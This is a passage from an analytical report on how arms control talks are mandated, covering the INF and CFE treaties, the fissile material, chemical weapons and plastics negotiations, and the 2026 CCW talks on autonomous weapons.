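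The CFE Treaty's omissions caused trouble almost at once. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the Soviet military sent 8,000 tanks to divisions in Asia or to depots beyond the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. It also reassigned three army divisions to coastal defence under the navy and claimed that their equipment was exempt. After the other parties objected, the Soviet Union agreed in 1991 to count the equipment against its limits. The Federation's history also says that the parties had left aerial inspection and limits on troop numbers to later talks. They reached separate agreements on both in 1992. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

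### The Nuclear and Space Talks, 1985–1987

The United States and the Soviet Union deliberately made their talks on nuclear and space weapons broad from the start. They had already tried separate talks, beginning in November 1981, on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), the missiles that could reach Moscow from West Germany, or Western Europe from the Soviet Union, within minutes. President Reagan proposed that neither side have any such missiles on land. The Soviet Union refused because it already had hundreds in place and the United States had none. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, when NATO began to deploy American missiles in Europe, and talks on long-range missiles stopped soon afterwards.

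To restart the talks, each government had to agree to discuss what the other wanted to discuss. The Soviet Union was most worried about the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to defend against ballistic missiles, partly from space. The Americans wanted reductions in offensive missiles. On 8 January 1985 the two foreign ministers issued a joint statement that covered space weapons, strategic weapons and intermediate-range weapons. They agreed to have all the questions "considered and resolved in their interrelationship". Each side would send one delegation, divided into three groups. The talks opened in Geneva that March.

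For two years, Soviet policy on the package went back and forth. In late 1985 and early 1986 Gorbachev indicated that a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles was possible. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 he and Reagan came close to a deal that would remove these missiles from Europe and leave each side 100 warheads elsewhere. But Gorbachev would now accept the proposals only as a package, and the summit collapsed over how far the United States could test space defences. On 28 February 1987 he announced that the Soviet Union would sign a separate agreement on the missiles. He and Reagan signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987.

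The argument that the broad start caused delay is based on those dates. Reagan had proposed the basic exchange in 1981, and the negotiators finished quickly once the missiles were separated from the other subjects. If the 1985 statement had allowed early agreements on a single subject, the two leaders might have left Reykjavik with a treaty on missiles in Europe.

However, separate talks had already failed, and the Soviet Union might not have returned to Geneva in 1985 if space weapons had been off the agenda. The combined talks also helped produce terms that negotiators later used, including the European part of the bargain at Reykjavik. The statement did not change between 1985 and 1987, while Soviet policy went from linking the subjects to separating them and then linking them again. So the delay after Reykjavik seems to have come more from how Gorbachev interpreted the package than from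 having all three subjects on the agenda. He may have given up the link because the US Congress was restricting tests of space defences anyway, or because he wanted a visible success to support his reforms at home.

A mandate can reduce this risk if it separates the subjects of the talks from the conditions for signing. The 1985 statement set up three working groups, which made it fairly easy to continue with one of them alone, but it included no agreed way for one group to finish before the others. The equivalent in the earlier worked example would be A and B putting chip exports on the list without settling whether they could sign the rest separately.

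Within this narrower subject, the negotiators then widened the deal. They extended it from missiles in Europe to missiles anywhere in the world and added shorter-range ones, so the treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that rules of this kind cover both because inspectors can see a missile's class more easily than its type of warhead. The broader ban was therefore easier to verify, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it.

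Agreement on strategic weapons took longer. In September 1989 the Soviet Union stopped making a treaty on them conditional on space defences, and the two presidents signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in July 1991. The space group never produced a treaty. The INF Treaty also left out missiles on ships and aircraft, and it bound only the United States and the Soviet Union. The Trump administration later withdrew the United States from the treaty (Congressional Research Service, *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, 2021). American officials cited a Russian missile that they regarded as a violation, and complained that China could still build weapons the treaty banned for the United States.

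### Do narrow talks succeed because the subjects are easy?

The contrast between narrow and broad becomes less tidy when the failed attempts are counted too.

| Talks | Subject at the start | Time spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva test conference, 1958–62 | All nuclear tests | 39 months | No treaty |
| Moscow test talks, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and underwater | 10 days | Treaty |
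| MBFR, 1973–89 | Forces in seven Central European countries | 15 years | No treaty |
| CFE, 1989–90 | Land-based conventional forces from the Atlantic to the Urals | 20 months | Treaty |
| First INF talks, 1981–83 | Intermediate-range missiles | 24 months | No treaty |
| Nuclear and Space Talks as a package, 1985–87 | Missiles of two ranges and space weapons | 23 months | No treaty |
| INF as a separate subject, 1987 | Intermediate-range missiles | 9 months | Treaty |

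The first INF talks were as narrow as the later ones that succeeded, and MBFR covered a much smaller area than CFE. The short durations of the successful talks are also misleading, because their negotiators inherited years of work from the failed talks listed above them in the table.

Even a longer list with a clearer pattern would have a selection problem, because governments choose the scope of their talks and may choose a narrow one when they already expect to agree. Suppose half of all possible subjects are easy and half are hard, and governments agree on 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones whatever the scope of the talks. If they hold narrow talks on most of the easy subjects and include most of the hard ones in broad talks, narrow talks will produce agreement more often even though scope has no effect.

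| | Easy subjects | Hard subjects | Agreements | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow talks | 40 | 10 | 34 | 68% |
| Broad talks | 10 | 40 | 16 | 32% |

Narrow talks succeed more than twice as often as broad ones in this example, although scope has no effect on success. A researcher who saw only the last column would recommend narrow mandates to everyone, including governments negotiating hard subjects, whose chances would not improve.

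Khrushchev accepted the three-environment ban, and Gorbachev separated the missiles from the package, when each had already decided that he wanted a treaty. Narrowing the talks may have been how they carried out that decision, in which case these successes overstate how useful narrow talks are. But if governments turn to narrow talks only after broad ones have failed, the narrow talks get the difficult subjects and their success rate will understate their usefulness.

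Comparing the same subject at different times avoids some of this, because the technical difficulty stays roughly constant. A ban on atmospheric tests failed in 1959 and 1962 and succeeded in 1963. A proposal to eliminate intermediate-range missiles failed in 1981 and succeeded in 1987. Scope was about the same each time, so these comparisons show that relations between the parties, and what each had to lose, could decide the result. Cases where the scope changed but the governments and political conditions did not are harder to find. The closest is the months before and after February 1987, and even then Gorbachev's wish for a treaty was probably growing.

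### What larger collections can show

A large collection of agreements should reduce the influence of chance events and unusual leaders, provided that it includes failures and records how the talks began. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden maintains one of the largest, covering arms control agreements since 1817. According to the centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, it first released the collection in June 2024 and added more agreements a year later. In April 2026 about 60 researchers, students and arms control professionals spent two days analysing the collection, and the centre published some of their findings.

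Andersson Sundén and colleagues used 128 agreements to study the gap between the number of states that sign a treaty and the number that ratify it. They found no statistically significant link between the gap and the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of procedures for compliance and disputes, or whether the treaty had two parties or many. If anything, treaties with more verification had slightly smaller gaps. They concluded that domestic politics probably matters more, but they based this on individual cases and earlier research because they couldn't test it with their data.

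This is only limited evidence against the fear that a mandate with strict inspections will lead to a treaty nobody ratifies. Counting mechanisms treats a weak reporting duty much like a right to inspect a missile base. States also see a treaty's text before deciding whether to sign, so those most opposed to inspections may not sign and would then be left out of the calculation. A few agreements account for most of the gap, and the figures for them vary by source. The database has 33 states that signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it, while current United Nations records have 25. Finding no relationship in 128 varied agreements also does not rule out a moderate one.

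Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted the same 128 agreements by how parties check compliance. Nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Inspection technology did not get worse, so the fall suggests that political conditions affect what parties will accept. Wan and colleagues use this record to argue for a new process on autonomous weapons, with a shared goal, a deadline and voting. Their advice rests mainly on one case, the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which the United States, Russia and China did not sign.

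Neither study compares agreements by the scope of the mandate that began the talks. A database of agreements would also leave out MBFR, which produced no agreement in fifteen years. Researchers could use such a database to compare the scope of finished treaties, but this would mislead them about talks whose scope changed along the way. The 1963 test ban treaty, for example, would count as a narrow success, even though the talks had started with a comprehensive ban.

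Scharre and Lamberth include more failures. Their survey runs from ancient rules against poisoned arrows to this century's treaties, and counts an attempt as successful if states actually restrained themselves. By that standard, the medieval ban on crossbows failed, while tacit American and Soviet restraint over anti-satellite weapons succeeded for decades without any agreement. This standard is closer to the purpose of a treaty than a count of signatures is. They conclude that arms control works best when states place little value on the weapon compared with the harm it does, the rule is simple, parties can observe compliance, and few countries need to take part.

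They attribute part of the success of the 1995 ban on blinding lasers to its narrow subject. It prohibits lasers meant to blind people permanently but allows ones that dazzle them temporarily. They also cite the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who found that a narrow and clearly defined ban is more likely to be effective. But they argue that complete bans on a weapon have usually held better than rules that allow some uses. A mandate based on their findings would cover few kinds of weapons and avoid exceptions for each one. The 1963 test ban treaty did allow underground tests, but a government could tell from outside its rival's borders whether a test had broken the rule.

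*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) explains why the INF Treaty and START worked despite complicated rules. Only two countries had to agree, and the limits applied in peacetime. These advantages, rather than a good mandate, could account for some of the treaties' success.

The survey is limited evidence about how to start talks. Scharre and Lamberth rated the restraint that followed each rule by judgement, and did not record how its negotiators began. They gave the 1963 treaty, the 1996 comprehensive ban and several regional treaties a single entry on nuclear tests, rated "generally successful, with some exceptions", so the rating doesn't show whether the narrow 1963 ban or the broad 1996 one produced the restraint. They rated the INF Treaty as a success during the Cold War that later collapsed, and CFE as having collapsed too. Their table does not include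 MBFR.

Other studies draw even more heavily on successful cases. For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts and examined ten treaties, chosen partly for their ratifications and compliance. He found that favourable geopolitics was essential and that most treaties followed years or decades of preparation. CFE fits this pattern well, but MBFR had also had years of preparation by the 1980s, and a sample without failures can't show how often preparation fails to produce a treaty.

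Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* offers a better starting point because its dataset covers agreements proposed since 1945 as well as those that states signed. To use it for this question, researchers would need to add what each set of talks was initially supposed to cover, when the parties changed that scope, and how close their positions were at the start. These starting positions would be the hardest to code because governments tend to hide how much they would concede until the talks are over.

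For now, the individual cases are a better guide than the totals. They suggest that before leaving a subject out of a first AI agreement, negotiators should check whether the omission removes a real obstacle to verification and whether restricted activity could move into the omitted area. Both questions are difficult for AI. As Scharre and Lamberth point out, an autonomous weapon can look exactly like an ordinary one, and a government could change the weapon's software as soon as inspectors leave. They suggest that states worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could prohibit all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Like the INF Treaty's ban on conventional missiles, this would require the parties to give up more weapons so that they could check compliance.

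## How exact should the wording of a mandate be?

Governments that broadly agree on a subject still have to decide how exact the mandate's wording should be. The mandate can specify which materials or activities the talks cover and what should happen to them. It can also specify the legal form of the result, such as a treaty or a declaration. It can be exact about either, both or neither. For example, it might specify a binding treaty but describe the subject in words that the parties understand in two different ways.

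Vague wording is sometimes an accident of late-night drafting, but often the parties know they disagree and choose words that each can interpret in its own way. This deliberate ambiguity lets talks start but leaves the disagreement unresolved.

### When ambiguity pays

Suppose countries C and D are considering a ban on making a material used in nuclear weapons. C has a large stock of it and wants to ban only future production. D has a small stock and wants the treaty to cover existing stocks too. The values in the table are invented, and having no treaty counts as zero.

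| What the treaty covers | Value to C | Value to D |
|---|---|---|
| Future production only | +3 | −1 |
| Future production and half of existing stocks | +1 | +1 |
| Future production and all existing stocks | −1 | +3 |

A mandate that excluded stocks would keep country D away, and one that covered all of them would keep country C away. If the mandate leaves stocks open, both countries can attend and look for a compromise. If the values change in proportion to the share of stocks covered, any treaty that covers between 25% and 75% of stocks benefits both.

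Now suppose a treaty on all stocks would be worth −12 to C instead of −1. C would then accept coverage of at most 20% of stocks, while D would still need at least 25%, so no compromise would satisfy both. The ambiguous mandate could still bring them to the talks, because neither knows the other's figures, and they might spend years finding out that they can't agree.

In practice, the talks can change these values, since delegates learn more about the subject and governments change. But deliberate ambiguity has another drawback, because each delegation may present its own interpretation at home as the agreed one and later accuse the others of breaking their word.

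The three mandates below left different matters open.

| Mandate | What it settled | What it left open | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material, 1995 | A verifiable treaty against production for weapons | Whether to cover existing stocks | Three weeks of work in 1998, no treaty |
| Chemical weapons, 1984 | A convention against development, production and stockpiling | When to complete the text | Convention signed in 1993 |
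| Plastics, 2022 | A binding instrument on plastic pollution | Whether to limit plastic production | No treaty, talks due to resume in 2027 |

### The fissile material mandate of 1995

In December 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to stop countries producing fissile materials (plutonium and highly enriched uranium) for nuclear weapons. The task went to the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum that decides by consensus. According to the record of a 1994 meeting, members agreed in principle to set up a committee but could not agree on the committee's mandate.

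Gerald Shannon, the Canadian ambassador, consulted the members and reported a solution in March 1995. The Shannon mandate (Conference on Disarmament, 1995, document CD/1299) directs a committee to negotiate a "non-discriminatory, multilateral and internationally and effectively verifiable treaty". This wording is exact about the legal form and requires verification. But the treaty's subject is the "production" of fissile material for nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, and delegations disagreed about what that included. Shannon reported that some thought it meant future production only, some thought it included past production, and others also wanted to discuss how countries managed the material. He added that the mandate "does not preclude any delegation from raising" these issues, so everyone knew about the ambiguity when they accepted it.

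The committee did not meet for more than three years because India and other non-aligned states wanted parallel talks on nuclear disarmament, which the main nuclear powers refused. The delay had little to do with stocks. In June 1997 Japan's ambassador complained that there was still no prospect of starting, as FAS's *Fissile Material Production Cutoff Treaty [FMCT] Excerpts* (1997) records.

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and on 11 August the Conference finally established the committee. The decision, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, referred to Shannon's report and "the mandate contained therein". The annual session closed only weeks later (Johnson 1998, *Geneva Update No. 42*), and the committee's chair served for three weeks. The Conference has to renew its committees every year, and in 1999 it did not renew this one, mainly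 because China wanted negotiations on weapons in outer space and the United States would not agree to them.

The next dispute was over one of the mandate's most exact requirements, that the treaty be "effectively verifiable". In 2004 the United States concluded that it was "not realistically possible to verify the treaty in any meaningful way", which the Acronym Institute regarded as essentially a rejection of the Shannon mandate. Two years later the United States proposed a replacement mandate that kept "non-discriminatory" and "multilateral" but dropped "effectively verifiable". Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Draft Fissban Mandate, Text and Explanation* (2006) reproduces the text. The Obama administration returned to supporting a verifiable treaty in 2009, and that May the Conference agreed to begin talks based on Shannon's text.

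Pakistan joined that decision, then objected to the arrangements for carrying it out, and has blocked the negotiations ever since. Its main argument is that a ban on future production alone would lock in India's advantage in fissile material. In 2008 the countries that control nuclear exports had exempted India from their usual rules, so India could import fuel for civilian reactors and keep more of its own uranium for weapons. Pakistan wanted an assurance that the treaty would cover existing stocks. Shannon's formula let Pakistan raise the issue, but India and the main nuclear powers could still refuse to include stocks in the treaty.

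Pakistan could have let the talks begin and vetoed the result, but a government that expects to dislike the outcome is safer if it blocks the talks at the start. When India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty at the Conference in August 1996, other governments took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote a few weeks later. India did not have to sign, but it had lost control of the text.

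The wording probably contributed little to the failure, because Pakistan accepted the same words in 1998 and again in 2009. India's access to foreign uranium had changed in between. More exact wording would also have been hard to agree on, because India and the nuclear powers would have rejected a mandate that clearly included stocks, and Pakistan would have rejected one that clearly excluded them. Pakistan's position explains the deadlock since 2009, but not the fourteen years before it, when other governments blocked negotiations.

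Each of these governments could block the talks only because of the consensus rule. The General Assembly can act by vote, and in 2012 it set up an expert group over Pakistan's opposition. The group's 25 members could recommend aspects of a treaty "but not negotiate" one, according to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2023). They too had to use Shannon's text and work by consensus. If the Assembly had opened negotiations instead, there might well be a treaty by now. But Pakistan would probably have stayed out, giving India a reason to stay out too. Both are among the countries whose production the treaty most needs to stop.

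### The chemical weapons mandate of 1984

The same forum produced a treaty on chemical weapons under the same consensus rule, so that rule alone cannot explain the failure on fissile material. In 1982 the forum, then called the Committee on Disarmament, re-established a working group under a mandate that referred to the "negotiation and elaboration" of a convention. In 1984, as the Conference on Disarmament, it authorised a committee to begin full negotiations and prepare the text of the convention "except for its final drafting".

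This mandate was fairly exact about both the subject and the legal form. It called for a convention that would prohibit the development, production and stockpiling of chemical weapons and require countries to destroy the ones they had. The exception for final drafting was also clear. The committee could not complete the text without another decision, so governments that were unwilling to commit could still work on the articles. The United States, for example, was asking Congress for money for new chemical weapons at the time.

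A limit of this kind does not always get talks started. *Conference on Disarmament ends work for 1984* reports that in the same year members could not agree on any mandate for a committee on a nuclear test ban. The Soviet bloc and many non-aligned states wanted that committee to negotiate, while the United States and its allies offered only discussion. On chemical weapons, all the major powers at least said they wanted a convention. The United States, the Soviet Union and China each brought new proposals in 1984, which Rolf Ekeus of Sweden, who chaired the chemical weapons committee, called a "hopeful sign".

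In 1985 the committee produced "preliminary formulations" as a basis for further work, according to *1985 Conference on Disarmament concludes*. Delegates kept revising a draft each year, marking the passages they disputed, and drafted most of a treaty despite the limit.

They made slow progress mainly because governments disagreed about inspections and about keeping some weapons. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted mandatory inspections of suspected sites at short notice. In May 1991, after a war in which American troops had faced the threat of Iraqi chemical weapons, President George H. W. Bush gave up both the right to retaliate with such weapons and an earlier plan to keep a small part of the American stock. The following month the Conference gave the committee a stronger mandate, which aimed for final agreement by 1992. The new mandate very probably also allowed final drafting, which the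 earlier one had excluded.

The committee's last chairman, Adolf Ritter von Wagner of Germany, put forward a compromise text in 1992, and the Conference adopted it that September. The General Assembly commended it without a vote, and governments began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in Paris in January 1993. The convention also bans the use of chemical weapons, which the 1984 mandate had not mentioned. The 1925 Geneva Protocol already prohibited use, but many of its parties had reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The mandate's exact definition of the subject didn't stop the negotiators from adding a ban on use once they all agreed.

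The end of the Cold War and the war with Iraq explain the timing better than the mandate does. The Conference strengthened the mandate after the United States had changed its position, so the new wording mostly recorded that change. The earlier limit may have helped by keeping delegates at work on a draft for seven years. When the politics changed, they needed only about fifteen months to finish it.

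### The plastics mandate of 2022

In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly, which had replaced the body that wrote the mercury mandate, adopted resolution 5/14, *End plastic pollution*. The resolution created a committee to develop "an international legally binding instrument on plastic pollution", using an approach that "addresses the full life cycle of plastic", and aimed to finish the work by the end of 2024. An earlier draft before the Assembly had "marine" in brackets, which negotiators use to mark text they have not agreed on. Governments dropped the limit to marine plastic, which made the subject broader but no more exact.

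The resolution does not define "full life cycle". Paragraph 3(b) calls for provisions to promote "sustainable production and consumption of plastics" through, among other things, product design and waste management. Governments that want to limit production can cite "production" and "full life cycle". Governments that oppose limits can reply that the paragraph names only design and waste management as methods. They can also point out that the resolution mentions reducing pollution but never reducing plastic, whereas the mercury mandate called for a reduction in supply. Waste Today's *UN Environment Assembly endorses resolution to address the life cycle of plastics* reports that the main association of chemical manufacturers welcomed the "broad mandate" for its flexibility.

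Defining the plastic life cycle might not have helped. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025), some countries cited the International Organization for Standardization's definition, which runs from "raw material acquisition" to "final disposal". In private discussions, some opponents of production limits admitted that their own definition was legal and political, not scientific. They understood the usual meaning but rejected it because they wanted to protect their right to exploit their natural resources.

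Even the exact part of the mandate left room for dispute. The instrument had to be binding, but it "could include both binding and voluntary approaches", so delegates still had to argue over whether each duty would be mandatory. The resolution also set no decision rule. The committee provisionally applied its draft rules, except for a few in brackets, including one that would have allowed a vote when consensus failed. So a majority could not settle disagreements about what the mandate covered.

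By the middle of 2024, negotiators had cut sixteen options for the treaty's scope to two, one covering the whole plastics industry and the other focused on pollution control (Eco-Business' *Chair of global plastics treaty talks seeks to hasten consensus*). This shortened the text but did not resolve the main disagreement. The session in Busan, South Korea, from 25 November to 2 December 2024 was supposed to be the last. Delegates disagreed about whether the mandate covered production, products or chemicals of concern, according to IISD's *Plastic Treaty INC-5 to Resume Talks in 2025*. Near the end, the chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, issued a draft that had no article on scope and whose article on production was still full of brackets, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported.

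Delegates from 183 countries resumed the session in Geneva in August 2025. Some wanted a global target for production and consumption, while others wanted to delete the whole article. With two days left, Vayas proposed a text with no provisions on scope or sustainable production, and dozens of delegations objected. He circulated a revision shortly before 1 a.m. on the final day, but the session ended a few hours later without an agreement. In the closing debate, Uganda complained that the revised text had "veered off the mandate", while Uruguay supported the text as consistent with the mandate.

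The production dispute was not the only reason for the failure. Earth Negotiations Bulletin also described poor organisation, distrust of the chair, and disagreement over who would pay. Finance is still a useful comparison because the mandate had left it open too, calling only for the committee to consider a funding mechanism and the option of a new multilateral fund. In Geneva, negotiators discussed combining a new fund with an existing one and welcomed a simplified text as a basis for further work. The same delegates, under the same chair and rules, found no compromise on production, even when some proposed non-binding wording. They could divide the costs of a fund between countries, but oil producers feared that any mention of production would lead to limits later.

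Before the Geneva session closed, Indonesia called for a new mandate from the Assembly. Some delegates feared that a new mandate would leave the committee with little beyond waste management. IPEN, a network of environmental groups, urged governments at the Assembly's next meeting to "reaffirm, not reinterpret" the resolution, which remained the basis for the talks.

Vayas resigned, and on 7 February 2026 the committee met for one day to choose his successor. EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution* confirms that delegates held no substantive negotiations. After hours without consensus, 156 countries voted, and Julio Cordano of Chile won in the second round, according to Eurocom's *Чилийски дипломат поема преговорите за глобален договор срещу пластмасовото замърсяване* (2026). The vote was probably not the breakthrough some campaigners thought it might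 be, since the committee had already elected other officers by vote in 2023 without extending voting to the treaty's contents.

In August 2026 Cordano published an informal "Aid to Negotiations" to prepare for meetings in Bangkok the following month. A lawyer at the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, complained that he had bracketed or removed the word "production". He replied that such decisions belonged to the member states (Packaging Insights' *UN Global Plastics Treaty*). Other critics argued that the document could not fulfil resolution 5/14 (Renewable Matter's *Plastics treaty Cordano presents aid to negotiations but disappoints science*).

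Cordano also added an article on the treaty's scope. The version released at the end of November, quoted in Ocean Conservancy's *A Gut Punch*, would exclude hydrocarbons and anything derived from them from the treaty, as well as "[levels of] production of [monomers and] plastic polymers in primary forms". If delegates keep the words "levels of", the treaty could not limit how much plastic countries make, but it might still regulate how they make it. Deleting those words would prevent it from regulating raw plastic production at all.

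The article is more exact than the mandate, but it creates a new ambiguity. Because most plastic comes from oil and gas, a government might argue that plastic itself is a derivative of hydrocarbons and so outside the treaty. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reports that Cordano has said plastic products are not derivatives in this sense, but the parties would have to agree with him.

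At the end of 2026, countries' positions were much the same as in Busan. About 100 countries wanted the treaty to address production growth, and the European Union would not accept one that dealt only with waste. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers opposed any production limit. Senegal's delegate considered the 2022 resolution clear enough to define the scope without a new article, but it probably was not, since countries had argued about the scope for four years. Negotiations are due to resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

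### Which disputes can wait

In these cases, the wording successfully postponed a dispute over when to commit. Governments negotiating on chemical weapons could leave final drafting for later because they had accepted the same goal and could do useful work before they were ready to sign. It may also be safe to postpone a dispute over amounts, such as contributions to a fund, if the parties can settle on a figure between their positions. The plastics talks give only modest support for this, since the proposed new fund was still in brackets in late 2026.

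Wording did not resolve disputes in which one side refused to include a subject in the treaty and another refused to leave it out. India and Pakistan had such a dispute over existing stocks, as did Saudi Arabia and the European Union over plastic production. In both cases, ambiguity helped produce a mandate, but not a treaty that all parties would accept. Specifying the legal form exactly may have made the problem worse, because governments have more to fear from an unclear subject when the result will bind them.

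Clearer drafting in 1995 or 2022 would probably have exposed the disagreement sooner but not resolved it. Before adopting an ambiguous phrase, negotiators could ask each government privately whether it would sign a treaty based on the other side's interpretation, or on anything in between. Some governments would bluff, but if both sides keep refusing every version, negotiators could narrow the subject until both sides agree on it, or at least write into the mandate a date and a voting rule for deciding what the phrase covers.

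## Why did the autonomous weapons talks get a mandate to "elaborate" but not to "negotiate"?

The parties to the CCW settled on "elaborate" because they decide by consensus and Russia would not accept "negotiate". They changed the word in the early hours of 21 November 2026, at the end of a conference where most governments had wanted to open talks on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. Even the draft with "negotiate" no longer promised a treaty, because its supporters had given up that point earlier in the night.

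### The mandates since 2014

The parties first discussed the subject at informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Their mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, was only "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area. In December 2016 the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group was open to all parties and had ten days of meetings in 2017 to prepare a report. When the parties renewed it for 2018, they required it to work and adopt its report by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017).

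By the next review conference, in December 2021, 40 countries had called for new international law. Human Rights Watch (2021), a co-founder of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing negotiations. The United States proposed two years of work on a code of conduct, but few others supported the proposal. Instead, the parties told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). So "elaborate" was already in a CCW mandate five years before the dispute over it.

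In 2023 the parties gave the group the more definite task of drafting "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) reproduces this text, which the Government of the Netherlands' briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* calls a "carefully crafted formula". Because the wording left the legal form open, governments that opposed binding rules and governments that wanted them could work on the elements together.

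| Decision | Operative words | Legal form of the result |
|---|---|---|
| For the 2014 meeting | "discuss the questions" | None sought |
| 2016 | "establish" an expert group | None sought |
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | Not specified |
| 2023 | "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" | Left open |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Left open |

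The verb in the group's mandate has changed little since 2021. The official French text of the 2023 mandate even uses "élaboration" where the English has "formulate" (United Nations, 2025). What the group had to produce changed more, from measures of any kind to the elements of an instrument and then to the instrument itself.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group met for 30 days over three years under Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who gave delegates a single draft to revise. The December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), made every agreement provisional under the rule that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". This let governments trade concessions in one paragraph for gains in another, but it also let any government reopen the whole draft in the final week.

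The group adopted its report on the night of 4–5 September 2026. A few days later, In den Bosch presented it to the committee preparing the review conference, and delegations described the mandate they wanted next. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* includes an automatic transcript of their speeches.

The experts had agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, which the American delegate said had "long eluded us". They also agreed that international humanitarian law, the rules on how armies may fight, applies to these weapons, and that complying with it requires human control and judgement. The text includes measures to reduce risks at various stages of a weapon's life and to keep people accountable for its use. According to Human Rights Watch, it also restricts systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

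Supporters of strong rules conceded a lot to get this mandate. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version no longer refers to the design and development of weapons or to ethical considerations. It also covers only humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law. Humanitarian law governs armed conflict, so a text limited to it would barely cover a government that used autonomous weapons against its own people in peacetime. Removing the reference to ethics also leaves less support for people who object to a machine deciding to kill someone even when the strike is lawful.

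The experts also removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Brazil's delegate complained that reliability, predictability and traceability had been in every previous version, and that the language on prohibitions was now weaker. Human Rights Watch attributes the changes to "certain states, including Russia and the United States". NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a similar account from the Washington Post, which relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks.

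The governments had agreed on the text while disagreeing about what it was for. Austria's delegate wanted the elements to be the basis for a treaty, despite saying that a few delegations had introduced some of the largest changes at the last minute. The American delegate praised the same elements and asked for more time to study how existing law applies.

### Is existing law enough?

The United States argues that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, so governments should concentrate on clarifying it. In September the US delegate asked the group to work out how existing rules apply and which measures would help states comply. Russia's delegate said that Russia saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions.

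Humanitarian law forbids attacks that do not distinguish between fighters and civilians, whatever the weapon. A commander who releases a drone that can't tell them apart is already breaking the law. On this view, a new ban would either repeat existing rules or outlaw weapons that could be used lawfully. Russia's delegate also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm in war.

Supporters of a treaty reply that general rules leave too much to each government. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", and New Zealand wanted common obligations and standards. Russia shows why they worry, since it accepts the need for human control but would let each state decide what form that control takes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adds that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer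 robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. A commander who doesn't know roughly what a weapon will hit can't judge beforehand whether using it is lawful.

The CCW is some evidence against the American argument. Its protocols contain specific rules on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, although general humanitarian law already applied to all of them. Governments evidently thought the general law was not enough for those weapons.

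It is also hard to clarify a law without changing what it requires. If existing law is enough, the United States would lose little from a treaty that only restated it, except the freedom to interpret the law for itself, which may be what American officials want to keep. They could reasonably argue that it is too early to agree on one interpretation, and the US delegate stressed how quickly the technology and state practice are changing.

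### The November conference

Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening negotiations. The Guardian, as relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, reported that they wanted a binding treaty within one year and that more than 100 states were calling for new law. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but only a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. The United States wanted five years, according to a report by the German news site heise online, reposted by Head Topics as *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*.

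On the opening day, 16 November 2026, Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, as The Straits Times reported in *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that the same objection had forced the parties to hold their November 2024 meeting informally. In 2026 the objection forced delegates to meet in private for much of the week, and they did not complete their five-yearly review of the existing protocols. On the last day, the delegation of Egypt, which has signed the Convention but not joined it, shouted at the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, because the talks had excluded several non-member states.

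Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but he gives a detailed account of how the text changed in the closed sessions.

| Time | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol or an "instrument or instruments" |
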